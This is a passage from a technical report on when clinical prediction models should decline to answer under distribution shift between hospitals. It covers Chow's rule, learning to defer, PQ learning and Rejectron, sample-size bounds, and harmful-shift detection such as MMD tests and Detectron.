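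With these costs, a needless referral wastes at most 3 units, while a wrong decision to answer can waste up to 47. B can therefore have good reason to refer an unfamiliar patient without knowing the model's true error rate. If the rate is either 3% or 30%, referral has the lower average cost when the chance of 30% is greater than one in nine.

Lowering the threshold to 2% would let B catch the overconfident answer, but B would also refer every familiar patient at 3%, doubling the cost of each from 1.5 to 3. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds did better on remote-sensing images, but B would need labeled patients to choose them.

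B can also check separately for unfamiliar patients. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs the model can't correctly relate to the label, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. Confidence thresholds suit ambiguity rejection. For novelty rejection, a separate program can compare each patient with A's records before the model runs. This needs no labels from B and works with a purchased model that B can't change. However, as Hendrickx and colleagues note, it doesn't use information about where the model makes mistakes. It will therefore refer some unfamiliar patients whom the model would have assessed correctly.

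Such a check might find a gap like the one described in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021), where a model predicts how likely a treatment is to succeed although its training data include nobody at high risk from that treatment. The paper bases its theory on a fixed penalty for declining to predict, like Chow's.

### What referral depends on

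The 3-unit referral assumes that someone better placed than the model can take the case, has time for it, and knows that the model has declined. Any of these assumptions can be wrong.

At a clinic without specialists, the reviewer may be a family doctor. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) suggests comparing possible reviewers by giving each a base cost plus a cost for being wrong. Suppose the family doctor has a base cost of 2 units and errs 10% of the time, while a specialist two hours away has a base cost of 10 units and errs 2% of the time. For the patient with a 15% chance of a model error, the expected cost is 7.5 units for the model's answer, 7 for the family doctor and 11 for the specialist. Rejection now saves half a unit instead of 4.5. If the family doctor erred 12% of the time, the clinic would do better to use the model's answer.

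The benefit of declining depends on how often the reviewing doctor is wrong about the patients the model rejects, who may be hard for anyone to diagnose. If the inputs do not determine the diagnosis, a doctor who sees only those inputs has little advantage over the model. The doctor may do much better by examining the patient or ordering another test.

In an emergency, the wait for a specialist can add more to the rejection cost than the review itself does. If the wait adds 10 units of expected harm, the threshold rises from 6% to 26%, and the patient at 15% should get the model's answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a form of Chow's rule where the rejection cost can differ from case to case, so the model could decline less readily for patients who cannot wait. But emergency staff may have a protocol they can follow without the model. If so, a rejection need not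 cause a delay, and B should compare the model's answer with the protocol.

Limited staff time also means that one patient's referral can affect another's. At 15 minutes each, 2,000 referrals take 500 hours, which a department might manage over a year. But if a scanner update makes every image look unfamiliar to the model, hundreds of referrals could arrive in a day and delay one another. Reviewers may also become less accurate as the day goes on. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of cancer-free cases wrongly flagged rose from about 17% in the early morning to about 28% in the late morning. The study compared times of day, so it does not show how much of the increase came from workload.

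Mou and colleagues propose a system that tracks whether a reviewer's recent answers were correct and refers fewer cases to them when their accuracy falls. It outperformed standard methods in tests with simulated reviewers. In practice, someone would have to verify the reviewer's answers, which would require labels that are in short supply at the new hospital.

Staff also need to know when the model has declined. If a sepsis system displays only high-risk alerts, a rejected patient looks the same as a low-risk one. A nurse who takes the missing alert to mean "low risk" will treat the patient as if the model had answered "no sepsis". If that answer has a 15% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is again 7.5 units. B would record this patient as a rejection, so the selective error would not include any mistake.

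An explicit notice may not fully solve this. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians who saw such a notice missed more needed treatments than they did without AI (42% compared with 31%). The danger is smaller when a case gets a full review by default. If a model is used to remove normal scans from a radiologist's list, a scan it declines to classify stays on the list, and the radiologist reads it even if nobody notices that the model declined.

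### Showing the answer with its uncertainty

B could instead show every answer with its uncertainty. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) gives the example of a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" would probably be right, but knowing that the risk is 30% might change the patient's care considerably. A standard selective classifier may answer only for patients whose outcome is clear, and radiologists need less help with those patients.

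A single risk figure can also hide how stable the estimate is. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) refitted a heart disease model on 1,000 resampled versions of its data. Two patients had similar average risks, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation of the estimates was 7.6 percentage points for one and 15.3 for the other. A doctor who saw this could order more tests for the patient with the less stable estimate. Kompa and colleagues support letting models abstain, but as a signal that a person should look at the case. They say the model's output could still be visible.

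Showing every answer with an uncertainty estimate is harder to justify after a shift, because the estimate may be wrong too. Displaying "3% chance of error" beside the answer for B's unfamiliar patient would only make the answer look safer. Kompa and colleagues expect a properly calibrated model to report high uncertainty for patients outside the usual range, but B cannot assume that its model is calibrated for them.

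*Calibrated Selective Classification* therefore proposes that a model decline when its confidence is unreliable, even if that confidence is high. The 30% estimate is worth showing if about 30% of the patients who receive it develop cancer. The system learns when to decline by training on artificially altered versions of the source data, so it needs no labels from B. Compared with standard confidence-based rejection, it reduced a measure of calibration error across acceptance rates by 18–25%. It may not work on a shift unlike those in training.

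For a familiar patient with ambiguous findings, B should usually show the risk estimate, since a doctor learns more from an accurate 30% than from a blank. The case for withholding the estimate is stronger when the patient is unfamiliar. B could also show it with a warning, but that would help only if clinicians can discount a number they have already seen. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians did worse when shown wrong outputs than with no AI, though they did not test outputs that carried a warning.

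### Automated driving

When a hospital model declines, staff can care for the patient as they did before the hospital had it. A self-driving car on a highway needs a safe fallback, such as a controlled stop at the roadside, because it keeps moving when its software cannot interpret the road, and the person inside may be asleep or unable to drive. Stopping has its own risks, especially in a tunnel or a fast lane, and these replace the referral cost in Chow's rule. Most clinical prediction models only advise staff, but a program that controlled an insulin pump would also need a fallback, such as a preset dose.

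## What theory guarantees from unlabeled data

Hospital B can apply Chow's rule only if it knows how likely the model is to be wrong, and it doesn't know this for unfamiliar patients. Learning theorists have worked out what B can still guarantee if it has A's labeled records, its own unlabeled records and a model that may decline. They allow the two hospitals' patients to differ in any way, so the guarantees apply widely but are often weak.

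P is the distribution of patient inputs at A, and Q is the distribution at B. The basic results assume that one fixed rule, f, gives the correct label from the inputs at both hospitals. This is a strict form of covariate shift, in which identical inputs always have identical labels.

### Why a model that always answers can fail

Suppose all of A's patients are adults and 20% of B's are children. Imagine two versions of B with identical patient inputs, one where every child has the disease and one where none does. A's records and B's unlabeled records are the same in both versions, so any method would produce the same model for both, however many of these records it had. The model's answer for each child is wrong in one of the two versions, so in at least one version it gets at least half of the children wrong, which is at least 10% of all B's patients.

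The usual approach is to assume that the hospitals are similar. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies which assumptions about the two distributions are enough, given labeled source data and unlabeled target data. One common assumption is that no kind of patient is more than, for example, ten times as common at B as at A. This fails here because B has children and A has none. Even under strong assumptions, B may need a great deal of data. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that the total number of records needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of those records can be unlabeled ones from the target, which are cheaper to collect.

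### Why rejection also needs B's inputs

A model that is allowed to decline can do so for the children. But a rejection rule built only from A's records can still fail, and Goldwasser and colleagues explain why using an interval. Suppose a disease is present exactly when a blood value lies between two unknown limits, and none of A's patients has it. The diseased range must then fit into a gap between neighboring values in A's records, but nobody knows which one.

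A rule built without B's inputs could reject every gap, but then it would reject nearly every new patient, even at A. If it instead answers "healthy" in some gaps, B's patients may cluster in one where that answer is wrong. With B's unlabeled records, a program can count the patients in each gap and reject any gap that holds more than 50. The model then makes at most 50 errors on those records, because the diseased range lies inside a single gap.

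Goldwasser and colleagues also tested this on handwriting. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters and made two test sets. Half of each set was ordinary lowercase letters. The other half was capital letters in one set and, in the other, near-copies of letters that a classifier had misread, with 3,000 copies of one example for each letter. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to decline from training data alone, had an error rate of 0.8% on the set with capitals, but it misread the near-copies. With a simple program that learned to tell unlabeled test images from training images, the classifiers could reach low error on both sets while rejecting few ordinary letters. The unlabeled test images were therefore unnecessary for the capitals, which looked unusual individually, but they mattered for the near-copies, which were unusual only in number.

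### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues call the general task PQ learning. The learner receives labeled patients from P and unlabeled patients from Q. It returns a classifier, h, and a set, S, of the inputs that h will answer. Two rates measure the result:

- rej_P is the chance that a patient from A falls outside S.
- err_Q is the chance that a patient from B falls inside S and h gives the wrong label.

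Given enough data, a PQ learner for a class of rules must keep rej_P + err_Q at or below a chosen tolerance, ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for an unlucky sample. This must hold for any P, any Q and any correct rule f in the class.

The limit on rejections applies at A, even though the model is for use at B, because no method can guarantee few rejections at B. All of B's patients might be unlike A's, and then the model should reject all of them. Without any limit, a model could meet the error target by never answering. Limiting rejections at A means the model must usually answer for the kinds of patient it learned from.

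A limit at A also implies one at B, which depends on how far the hospitals differ:

rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all possible inputs. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common. If 80% of B's patients are distributed like A's and the other 20% are unlike any patient at A, TV is 0.2. A model that rejects at most 5% of A's patients would reject at most 25% of B's.

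This bound can be far too pessimistic. Suppose half of A's patients and 90% of B's are women, and the hospitals do not otherwise differ. TV is 0.4, so the bound allows a rejection rate of up to 45% at B, even though A has plenty of patients of both sexes. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a second bound that uses the density ratio. Rejected patients who are at most Λ times as common at B as at A make up at most Λ × rej_P of B's patients. In this example, Λ is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so B would reject at most 9%.

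For some kinds of data, neither bound is useful. If B's scanner leaves a faint mark on every image and A's does not, no image from B could have come from A. TV is then 1, and a model that abstained on every patient at B would satisfy the definition.

err_Q is a share of all of B's patients, so the selective error, which is a share of only the patients the model accepts, can be higher. Both rates are averages, so one group of patients may account for most of the rejections.

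### Rejectron on a one-threshold lab test

Rejectron is the algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose for PQ learning. It looks for other rules that fit A's records as well as the model does, and it rejects patients on whom those rules and the model disagree. It works as follows:

1. Train h on A's labeled patients.
2. Among all rules in the class, find the rule c with the highest score. The score is the share of B's patients who are still accepted and for whom c and h disagree, minus Λ times the share of A's patients for whom they disagree.
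3. If the score is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

The algorithm sets the penalty weight Λ to n + 1, where n is the number of patients in A. The penalty for a single disagreement on A's patients is therefore more than 1, which is more than c could gain on B's patients. In effect, c must agree with h on every patient from A.

Suppose, for example, that a patient is positive if a lab value is at or above some cutoff. At A, every value is either below 2, with a negative label, or above 4, with a positive label. Any cutoff from 2 to 4 fits these records perfectly, and the model learned 3. At B, 30% of patients have values between 3 and 4, 1% have values between 2 and 3, and the rest fall in the ranges seen at A. The tolerance is 5%.

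| Round | Best alternative cutoff | Accepted patients at B for whom it disagrees with 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 30%, with values from 3 to 4 | Above 5%, so reject these values |
| 2 | 2 | 1%, with values from 2 to 3 | Below 5%, so stop |

The final model rejects values between 3 and 4 and calls values between 2 and 3 negative. If the true cutoff is 4, the original model would have been wrong for 30% of B's patients, and rejection prevents all of those errors. If the true cutoff is 2, the final model is wrong for 1% of B's patients, which is within the tolerance, but it also refers 30% whom the original model would have labeled correctly. B cannot tell from the unlabeled records which cutoff is true, so it has to accept that these referrals may be unnecessary.

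The search in step 2 can use ordinary training software. The developer labels A's patients with h's answers and gives each a weight of n + 1, then adds B's accepted patients, labeling them with the opposite of h's answers and giving each a weight of 1. The rule that best fits this artificial data set is c. Detectron, a later method for detecting harmful shift, builds on Rejectron.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe URejectron, which needs no labels. It looks for pairs of rules that agree on A's patients but disagree on many of B's. In the lab test, cutoffs of 2 and 4 agree on all of A's patients and disagree on 31% of B's, so URejectron would reject both bands at once. It can work with a classifier that someone else trained and with more than two labels. However, it needs a harder search and may reject patients unnecessarily.

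### Why Rejectron works

The proof for errors relies on the true rule f being one of the candidates. Both f and h fit all of A's labels, so they agree on every patient from A. If the accepted patients h got wrong made up more than 5% of B's batch, f would score above 5% in step 2, and Rejectron would not stop. So when it does stop, h's errors on accepted patients make up at most 5% of the batch, even though the algorithm never identifies which candidate is f.

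In the proof for rejections, there are fewer than 20 rounds because each one rejects more than 5% of B's batch. No round rejects any patient in A's training records. New patients from A could still fall into the rejected region, but that region comes from fewer than 20 comparisons between fairly simple rules. A region this simple is unlikely to miss all of A's many training patients but contain a large share of new ones.

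Theorists make "fairly simple" precise with the VC dimension, the largest number of patients that a class of rules can label in every possible way. The class of single cutoffs has VC dimension 1 because it can label one patient positive or negative, but it cannot label the lower of two values positive and the higher one negative. The class of linear scores with nine inputs and a cutoff has VC dimension 10.

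### How many patients the guarantee needs

Theorem 5.2 in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper gives the amount of data. With n labeled patients from A, n unlabeled patients from B and a class of VC dimension d, define

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

If Rejectron runs with tolerance ε*, then with probability at least 1 − δ it rejects at most ε* of A's patients and makes errors on at most 2ε* of B's. For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and n = 100,000, ε* is about 0.099, so the limits are about 10% rejections at A and 20% errors at B.

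| Labeled patients from A, and the same number of unlabeled patients from B | Rejections at A, at most | Errors at B, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29% | 57% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 20% |
| 440,000 | 5% | 10% |
| 1.95 million | 2.5% | 5% |

Few hospitals have 440,000 labeled patients, and that figure is for a linear score with only nine inputs. A class with a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a neural network, would need more than 80 billion patients from each hospital for the same 5% limit on rejections. These are worst-case figures, and Rejectron may do much better on real data, but B could not use the theorem to show that it does.

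The guarantee is better for the batch of patients that Rejectron was given. With 100,000 patients from each hospital, Rejectron can keep errors on B's batch to about 6% while rejecting at most about 6% of a new group of 100,000 patients from A. This would suit a hospital that processes a backlog of scans together, but it is less useful in an emergency department, where the model must make predictions for patients who were not in the batch.

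One rejection rule can also serve several hospitals. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a vendor can mix the unlabeled patients from A and k target hospitals and run the learner with a tolerance of ε/(k + 1). The data requirement grows roughly with the inverse square of the tolerance. With three target hospitals, the tolerance is a quarter as large, so the vendor would need at least 16 times as many patients. The same approach would work for B's winter and summer patients, if B has records from both seasons.

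### Limits that no method can beat

Part of this penalty is unavoidable. Without a shift, the error bound for ordinary learning shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, so ten times as much data cuts it to about a tenth. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes and some pairs of hospitals, every learner's expected rejections plus errors are at least a constant times √(d/n). Ten times as much data cuts this lower bound only to about a third. The lower bound holds however many unlabeled patients B supplies, so they cannot make up for a shortage of labels at A. The guarantee on a batch, when an adversary may choose B's patients, requires on the order of d/ε² patients from each hospital.

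The guarantee also assumes that some rule in the class is always right, which is rarely true in medicine. Two patients can have identical vital signs and blood tests, but only one develops sepsis. Reviewers can disagree about which charts show sepsis. Theorists call learning without a perfect rule "agnostic".

Suppose the best rule has an error rate of η at both hospitals. For some hospitals and classes of rules, no learner can bring the expected sum of its error and rejection rates below the larger of η and √(η/8), even with unlimited data. With unlimited data, Rejectron guarantees an error rate of at most 2√(2η) + 2η at B and a rejection rate of at most 4√(2η) at A.

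| Best rule's error rate at both hospitals | Lower limit on errors plus rejections | Rejectron's errors at B, at most | Rejectron's rejections at A, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 9% | 18% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 30% | 57% |
| 5% | 7.9% | 73% | No limit |

In the last row, the formula gives an upper bound of 126% on rejections, which is no limit because rejections can't exceed 100%. The example model in this report has an error rate of 5% on familiar patients, so the theory gives B no useful guarantee for it. Choosing Rejectron's penalty weight also requires knowing η in advance.

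The guarantee is better when the wrong labels are random mistakes in copying a true rule, because a model trained on many extra labeled patients can correct the mistakes first. However, the number of extra patients grows with d × n²/δ², which is 40 trillion for n = 100,000 and the other values above.

### Paying a fixed price for each rejection

A hospital that can set a fixed penalty for referral can get a stronger guarantee. Kalai and Kanade set the penalty at 1 for an error and α for a rejection. With the earlier penalties of 50 units for an error and 3 for a referral, α is 3/50 = 0.06.

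Their method considers every rule that fits A's labels and chooses rejections to minimize the worst-case total cost. In the lab test, it would refer all patients with values between 2 and 4. That costs 0.31 × 3 = 0.93 units per patient at B, whatever the true cutoff. If the model answered for the 1% between 2 and 3, as Rejectron does, the cost could reach 0.30 × 3 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.4 units.

Kalai and Kanade prove that the expected cost, on the scale where an error counts as 1, is at most

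α × TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n) / n

With d = 10, n = 100,000 and a TV of 0.2, the bound is 0.012 + 0.0036, or 0.78 units per patient on the hospital's scale. Of this, 0.6 units is the cost of referring the unfamiliar fifth of patients, and 0.18 allows for the limited amount of data. The second term shrinks almost as fast as in ordinary learning, so using a fixed cost per referral avoids the √(d/n) limit on PQ learning. This is possible because the method minimizes cost at B directly and sets no separate limit on rejections at A.

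This guarantee holds on average over possible samples, and making it hold with high probability adds a term of order α/√n. It also assumes that a perfect rule exists. Kalai and Kanade's separate result for linear regression is closer to how hospitals use risk scores, because it allows identical patients to have different outcomes. It requires the average outcome to be the same linear function of the inputs at both hospitals.

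### Treatment over several steps

A treatment program makes a series of decisions, and each dose affects the patient's condition at the next decision. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to this case. One of its examples is a sepsis treatment program trained in an intensive care unit that recorded every dose, then used at a site where precise doses are unavailable. The unlabeled data are the successive conditions of patients at the new site.

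The SeqRejectron algorithm compares the program with a small set of alternatives that also fit the source records. It stops at the first step where any alternative would choose a different treatment. Running Rejectron separately at each step would need data that grow with the square of the number of steps, so 24 hourly decisions would need 576 times as much as one. SeqRejectron avoids this quadratic growth if the total possible harm does not grow with the number of steps.

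The basic guarantee requires clinicians at both sites to follow the same treatment policy, and it weakens as their policies diverge. Goel and colleagues prove that when clinicians treat identical patients differently, the number of labeled records must grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, where ε is the tolerance. Going from a 10% tolerance to 5% would take eight times as many records, compared with four times for fixed policies.

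### How long the computation takes

Even with enough patients, a computer may not be able to find the right rejections in a reasonable time. Rejectron needs software that always finds the best-fitting rule in the class, and for many simple classes no known method does this quickly. Developers can use ordinary training software instead, but then the proof no longer applies.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, show that PQ learning needs less than this. It is exactly as hard as reliable agnostic learning, which seeks a rule that produces almost no false positives, or almost no false negatives, and otherwise does as well as possible. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, separates patients by whether the model calls them positive or negative. Within each group, it trains rules to flag B's patients but almost none of A's, and it rejects the patients they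 flag. In the lab test, A's patients in the positive group all have values above 4, so a cutoff at 4 flags B's patients between 3 and 4.

Even so, the problem can be very hard, for example with a checklist rule such as "fever and low blood pressure and high lactate". A fast PQ learner for such checklists would also give a fast way to learn rules that are satisfied when at least one of several checklists is, and theorists have looked for such a method for decades without success. The difficulty arises when A's patients may have any distribution of inputs, so later work restricts that distribution.

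*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first PQ algorithms whose running time does not grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The method looks for a polynomial in the inputs whose average square is much larger among B's patients than A's. It rejects patients for whom the polynomial takes extreme values, and repeats until no such polynomial remains. Almost everyone in each rejected region is an outlier, so the method rejects few of A's patients.

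*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by making the comparison separately for patients the model classifies as positive and those it classifies as negative. Both methods require polynomials that lie just above and just below the true rule. The 2024 method requires the average squared gap between these polynomials to be small, whereas Iterative Chow Filtering requires only the average gap to be small, a condition that many more rules satisfy.

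| Source | Type of rule | Assumed distribution of A's inputs | Running time with m inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Linear score that is always right | Standard bell curve for each input, all independent | m^O(log 1/ε) |
| Goel and colleagues | Decision tree of size s | Independent yes/no inputs, each 50:50 | m^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Combination of a fixed number of linear scores | Single peak and thin tails, inputs standardized and uncorrelated | Polynomial in m, for a fixed tolerance |
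| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Several checklists joined by "or", total size s | Independent yes/no inputs, each 50:50 | m^O(log² s), for a fixed tolerance |

These assumptions apply only to A, and B's patients may have any distribution. But A's records would rarely satisfy the assumptions. If the yes/no inputs were diagnoses, each would have to be present in half of A's patients, and diabetes would have to be equally common in patients with and without kidney disease. Blood tests are often skewed, and doctors order them more often for sicker patients, so even the pattern of missing values carries information. A developer can rescale a skewed test or remove simple correlations, but that does not make the whole record follow a bell curve.

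The guarantee also weakens when even the best shared rule makes errors. If rejections at A are limited to 10% and the best shared rule is wrong for 1% of patients at each hospital, Iterative Chow Filtering guarantees at most about 21% errors at B, plus a small tolerance. If the shared rule is wrong for 5%, the limit rises to 105%, which is too high to rule anything out. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe this guarantee as the sharpest known.

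### Accepting or rejecting the whole site

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner reject a hospital outright. It compares labeled patients from A with unlabeled patients from B, and either returns a classifier or declines to provide one. With high probability, it must satisfy two conditions:

- Soundness: if it returns a classifier, the error rate at B is at most ε.
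- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution at both hospitals, it returns a classifier.

One test compares moments, which are averages of single inputs and of products of inputs. For example, the average of age multiplied by kidney disease can reveal a difference that the separate averages don't show. But the number of comparisons grows quickly, reaching about 316,000 with 50 inputs and products of up to four of them.

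Another test identifies the patients on whom rules that fit A's data could disagree, and checks that B has few of them. In the lab test example, these are the 31% of B's patients with values between 2 and 4. With a tolerance of 5%, the test would reject B as a whole, so B would lose correct answers for the other 69%.

Another drawback of the definition for hospitals is that completeness applies only when the two distributions are identical. A learner could reject every hospital whose patients differ at all from A's and still meet both conditions. Goel, Shetty and colleagues point out that moment comparisons can reject a site over a tiny shift. Their version accepts sites whose total variation distance from A is at most on the order of ε, but it still requires the assumptions about A's inputs.

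It might seem much easier to judge a whole site than each patient. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that if A's inputs may have any distribution, the two tasks are equally hard up to a reasonable increase in computing time. Their proof turns a site-level learner into a patient-level one. If the learner rejects B, its decision provides a little information about which patients come from which hospital. The algorithm uses this to divide the patients into groups and runs the learner again on each group. It continues until every group falls into one of these cases:

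- The learner accepts the group, so its classifier answers for those patients.
- Nearly everyone in the group comes from B, so the model rejects them.
- Nearly everyone comes from A, so any answer will do, because few of B's patients are affected.

Site-level learning is therefore also hard for simple rules such as linear scores, unless A's inputs have a convenient distribution. Klivans and colleagues show that a developer can avoid this difficulty for linear scores by choosing inputs and asking for their labels before seeing B's patients. A radiologist might be able to label a constructed image, but the approach fails for outcomes such as death within 30 days, which nobody can determine for an invented patient.

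### Why inputs cannot reveal concept shift

All these guarantees assume that the correct rule is the same at both hospitals, or that one rule works well at both. Suppose the lab values have the same distribution at A and B, and 20% of patients at each have values between 4 and 5. All of these patients have the disease at A, but none do at B, because a drug commonly used there raises the value in healthy people and isn't recorded in the model's input data.

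Every rule that fits A's labels classifies these patients as positive. Rejectron therefore finds no disagreement and rejects nobody, and a site-level test accepts B because the inputs are identical. The model is wrong for 20% of B's patients. A better algorithm would not help, because B's unlabeled records would look the same if the drug had no effect.

Theorists measure this problem with λ, the lowest sum of error rates at A and B that any single rule in the class can achieve. In this example λ is 20%, since every cutoff misclassifies those patients at one hospital or the other. Klivans and colleagues prove that no site-level learner can guarantee an error rate below a constant times λ, plus ε. B cannot calculate λ without labels of its own. The classical bound for models that always answer, which Tian (2024) presents in *Lecture 2*, has one term for the distance between the two hospitals'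 inputs and another for the difference between their labeling rules. B's unlabeled records help estimate only the first. Weighted conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of possible labels, assumes that the relation between inputs and labels is the same at both hospitals.

Label shift can cause the same trouble. In the earlier pneumonia example, most patients at A with a certain shadow on the X-ray did not have pneumonia, but most at B did. A has many patients with the shadow, so a rejection rule that looks for unfamiliar inputs would accept such patients at B. If the model answers "no pneumonia" for all 3,450 of them, it is wrong for 2,500.

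A few labels from B can reveal an error that no number of unlabeled records would. In the lab test with the drug, 20% of the model's answers are wrong. If B checked the diagnoses of 30 randomly chosen patients, the chance of finding no error would be 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. A real model also makes some errors at A, so B would need more than 30 labels to tell whether the model's error rate was higher at B.

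## Tests on stored records: detecting harm and adapting without labels

Researchers can test label-free methods on old records whose outcomes they know. They hide the target hospital's labels while the method raises an alarm or changes the model, then use the labels to check the result. The experiments below concern the model as a whole, specifically whether hospital B should install it and whether B can first improve it with unlabeled data.

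### Comparing the model's predictions

A patient's record can contain hundreds of measurements, and comparing all of them at once between hospitals requires data from many patients. The black-box shift estimator compares the model's predictions instead. B runs A's model on a batch of A's patients and a batch of its own, then checks whether the predicted risks have the same distribution in both. B does not need to see inside the model.

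One measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

The developer chooses a similarity function that is high for close predictions and low for distant ones. In a simple version, every prediction is "low risk" or "high risk", and the similarity is 1 if two predictions match and 0 if they do not. Suppose the model predicts low risk for 80% of A's patients and 50% of B's. Predictions for two random patients match 68% of the time if both are from A, 50% if both are from B, and 50% if one is from each hospital. MMD² is the sum of the two within-hospital rates minus twice the between-hospital rate, or 0.68 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0.18. It would be 0 if the hospitals had the same mix of predictions. A statistical test then checks whether the value is larger than chance would explain.

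This test can raise an alarm even when the model is working well, because B's patients may be sicker and the model may be right to predict higher risks for them. The test can also miss a real change, because very different groups of patients can produce the same distribution of predictions, as Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) point out in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*.

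### Seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at five academic and two community hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their model used 91 inputs, including laboratory tests and imaging reports, to predict each day whether a patient would die in the hospital within two weeks. They chose the combination of black-box predictions and MMD because it performed best on artificial shifts, such as random noise added to the records.

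Harm was measured with AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which depends heavily on the share of flagged patients who die.

| Change | Did the test detect a shift? | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| From academic to community hospitals | No | The model transferred |
| From community to academic hospitals | Yes | Age 65 and over: AUROC down 0.05. Younger patients: AUROC up 0.07, AUPRC down 0.26 |
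| More sensitive troponin test (for heart damage) at two hospitals | No | No shift to assess |
| Fewer BNP tests (for heart failure) at one hospital | Yes | AUROC down 0.26 for nervous system diseases and 0.23 for mental and neurodevelopmental disorders |
| Fewer D-dimer tests (for blood clots) at the same hospital | Yes | AUROC down 0.16 for digestive diseases, 0.11 for cancers and 0.09 for circulatory diseases |
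| COVID-19 | Only around April 2020, not over the whole period | A regularly updated model did better than a fixed one |

The laboratory results show why a hospital can't rely on a list of equipment changes. Ordering fewer BNP tests caused a detectable shift, but replacing the troponin test did not, even though it had seemed more likely to disrupt the model. The model can depend on how often doctors order a test, as well as on the results.

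Comparing predictions can show a shift between two kinds of hospital in only one direction, because the result depends on which model B is considering. A model trained at community hospitals and one trained at academic hospitals can make different predictions for the same patients. Comparing the inputs would give the same distance in both directions.

The reported margins of error understate the uncertainty in the drops for individual diseases. Subasri and colleagues calculated these margins by retraining the model five times from different random starting points, which captures the variation from training but not the uncertainty from having few patients with a given disease at one hospital.

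All the repairs required labels from the target hospitals. Training on all seven hospitals raised AUROC by about 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals, and pretraining on community hospitals alone raised it by 0.05 at community hospitals. But fine-tuning a model on more community data consistently made it worse at academic hospitals.

To detect changes over time, the researchers tested unlabeled data from the latest 14 days of patients against earlier data, and they updated the model with labeled data after an alarm. This worked better than updating on a fixed schedule. The best version used outcomes from the previous 60 days, which allowed for delays in recording deaths.

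The paper reports an AUROC advantage of 0.44 over a fixed model during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the fixed model would have scored at most 0.56, yet the same type of model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the paper's disease groups. The figure may be a misprint, or it may come from short periods with very few deaths.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. The simulation ran for 550 days, and the best alarm threshold was a p-value of 0.01. If B tested daily and nothing really changed, it should expect alarms on five or six of those days. They would probably come in clusters, because neighboring 14-day windows share most of their patients.

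### Detecting harm through disagreement

The Toronto test detects shifts, but the researchers then needed labels to learn which ones were harmful. Ginsberg and colleagues designed Detectron to focus on shifts that could make the model wrong. It adapts the idea behind Rejectron, the PQ learning algorithm, to assess a batch of patients as a whole.

Suppose B has installed a model and has 20 new patients. Detectron works as follows:

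1. Train another model on A's labeled records, with a small reward for disagreeing with the installed model on B's 20 patients.
2. Set aside the patients on whom the two disagree, and train another model to disagree on the rest. Stop after at most five models.
3. Record the share of the 20 patients on whom any of these models disagreed.
4. Repeat the process on 100 batches of 20 patients from A whom the installed model has not seen. Raise an alarm if the share at B is higher than in 95 of those batches.

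The reward for each disagreement is 1/(20 + 1), so disagreeing on all 20 patients counts for less than getting one more of A's patients right. The new models must therefore fit A's records first. They can change few of their answers for B's patients if A's records leave little doubt about similar patients. But if B's patients are unlike those in A's records, models that do equally well at A can give very different answers for them.

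Step 4 is necessary because flexible models can disagree on some patients even when nothing has shifted. For example, they might typically disagree on 3 of 20 unseen patients from A, and only 5% of the time on more than 6. Disagreement on 11 of B's patients would then raise an alarm.

Ginsberg and colleagues also tested a version that averages the models' predictions and measures the entropy, or uncertainty, of those averages. They used two medical data sets with known drops in performance, one of heart disease records from several countries and one of lymph-node tissue images from several hospitals. The table gives the share of harmful shifts that each method detected. It includes D3M, a later method from *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025).

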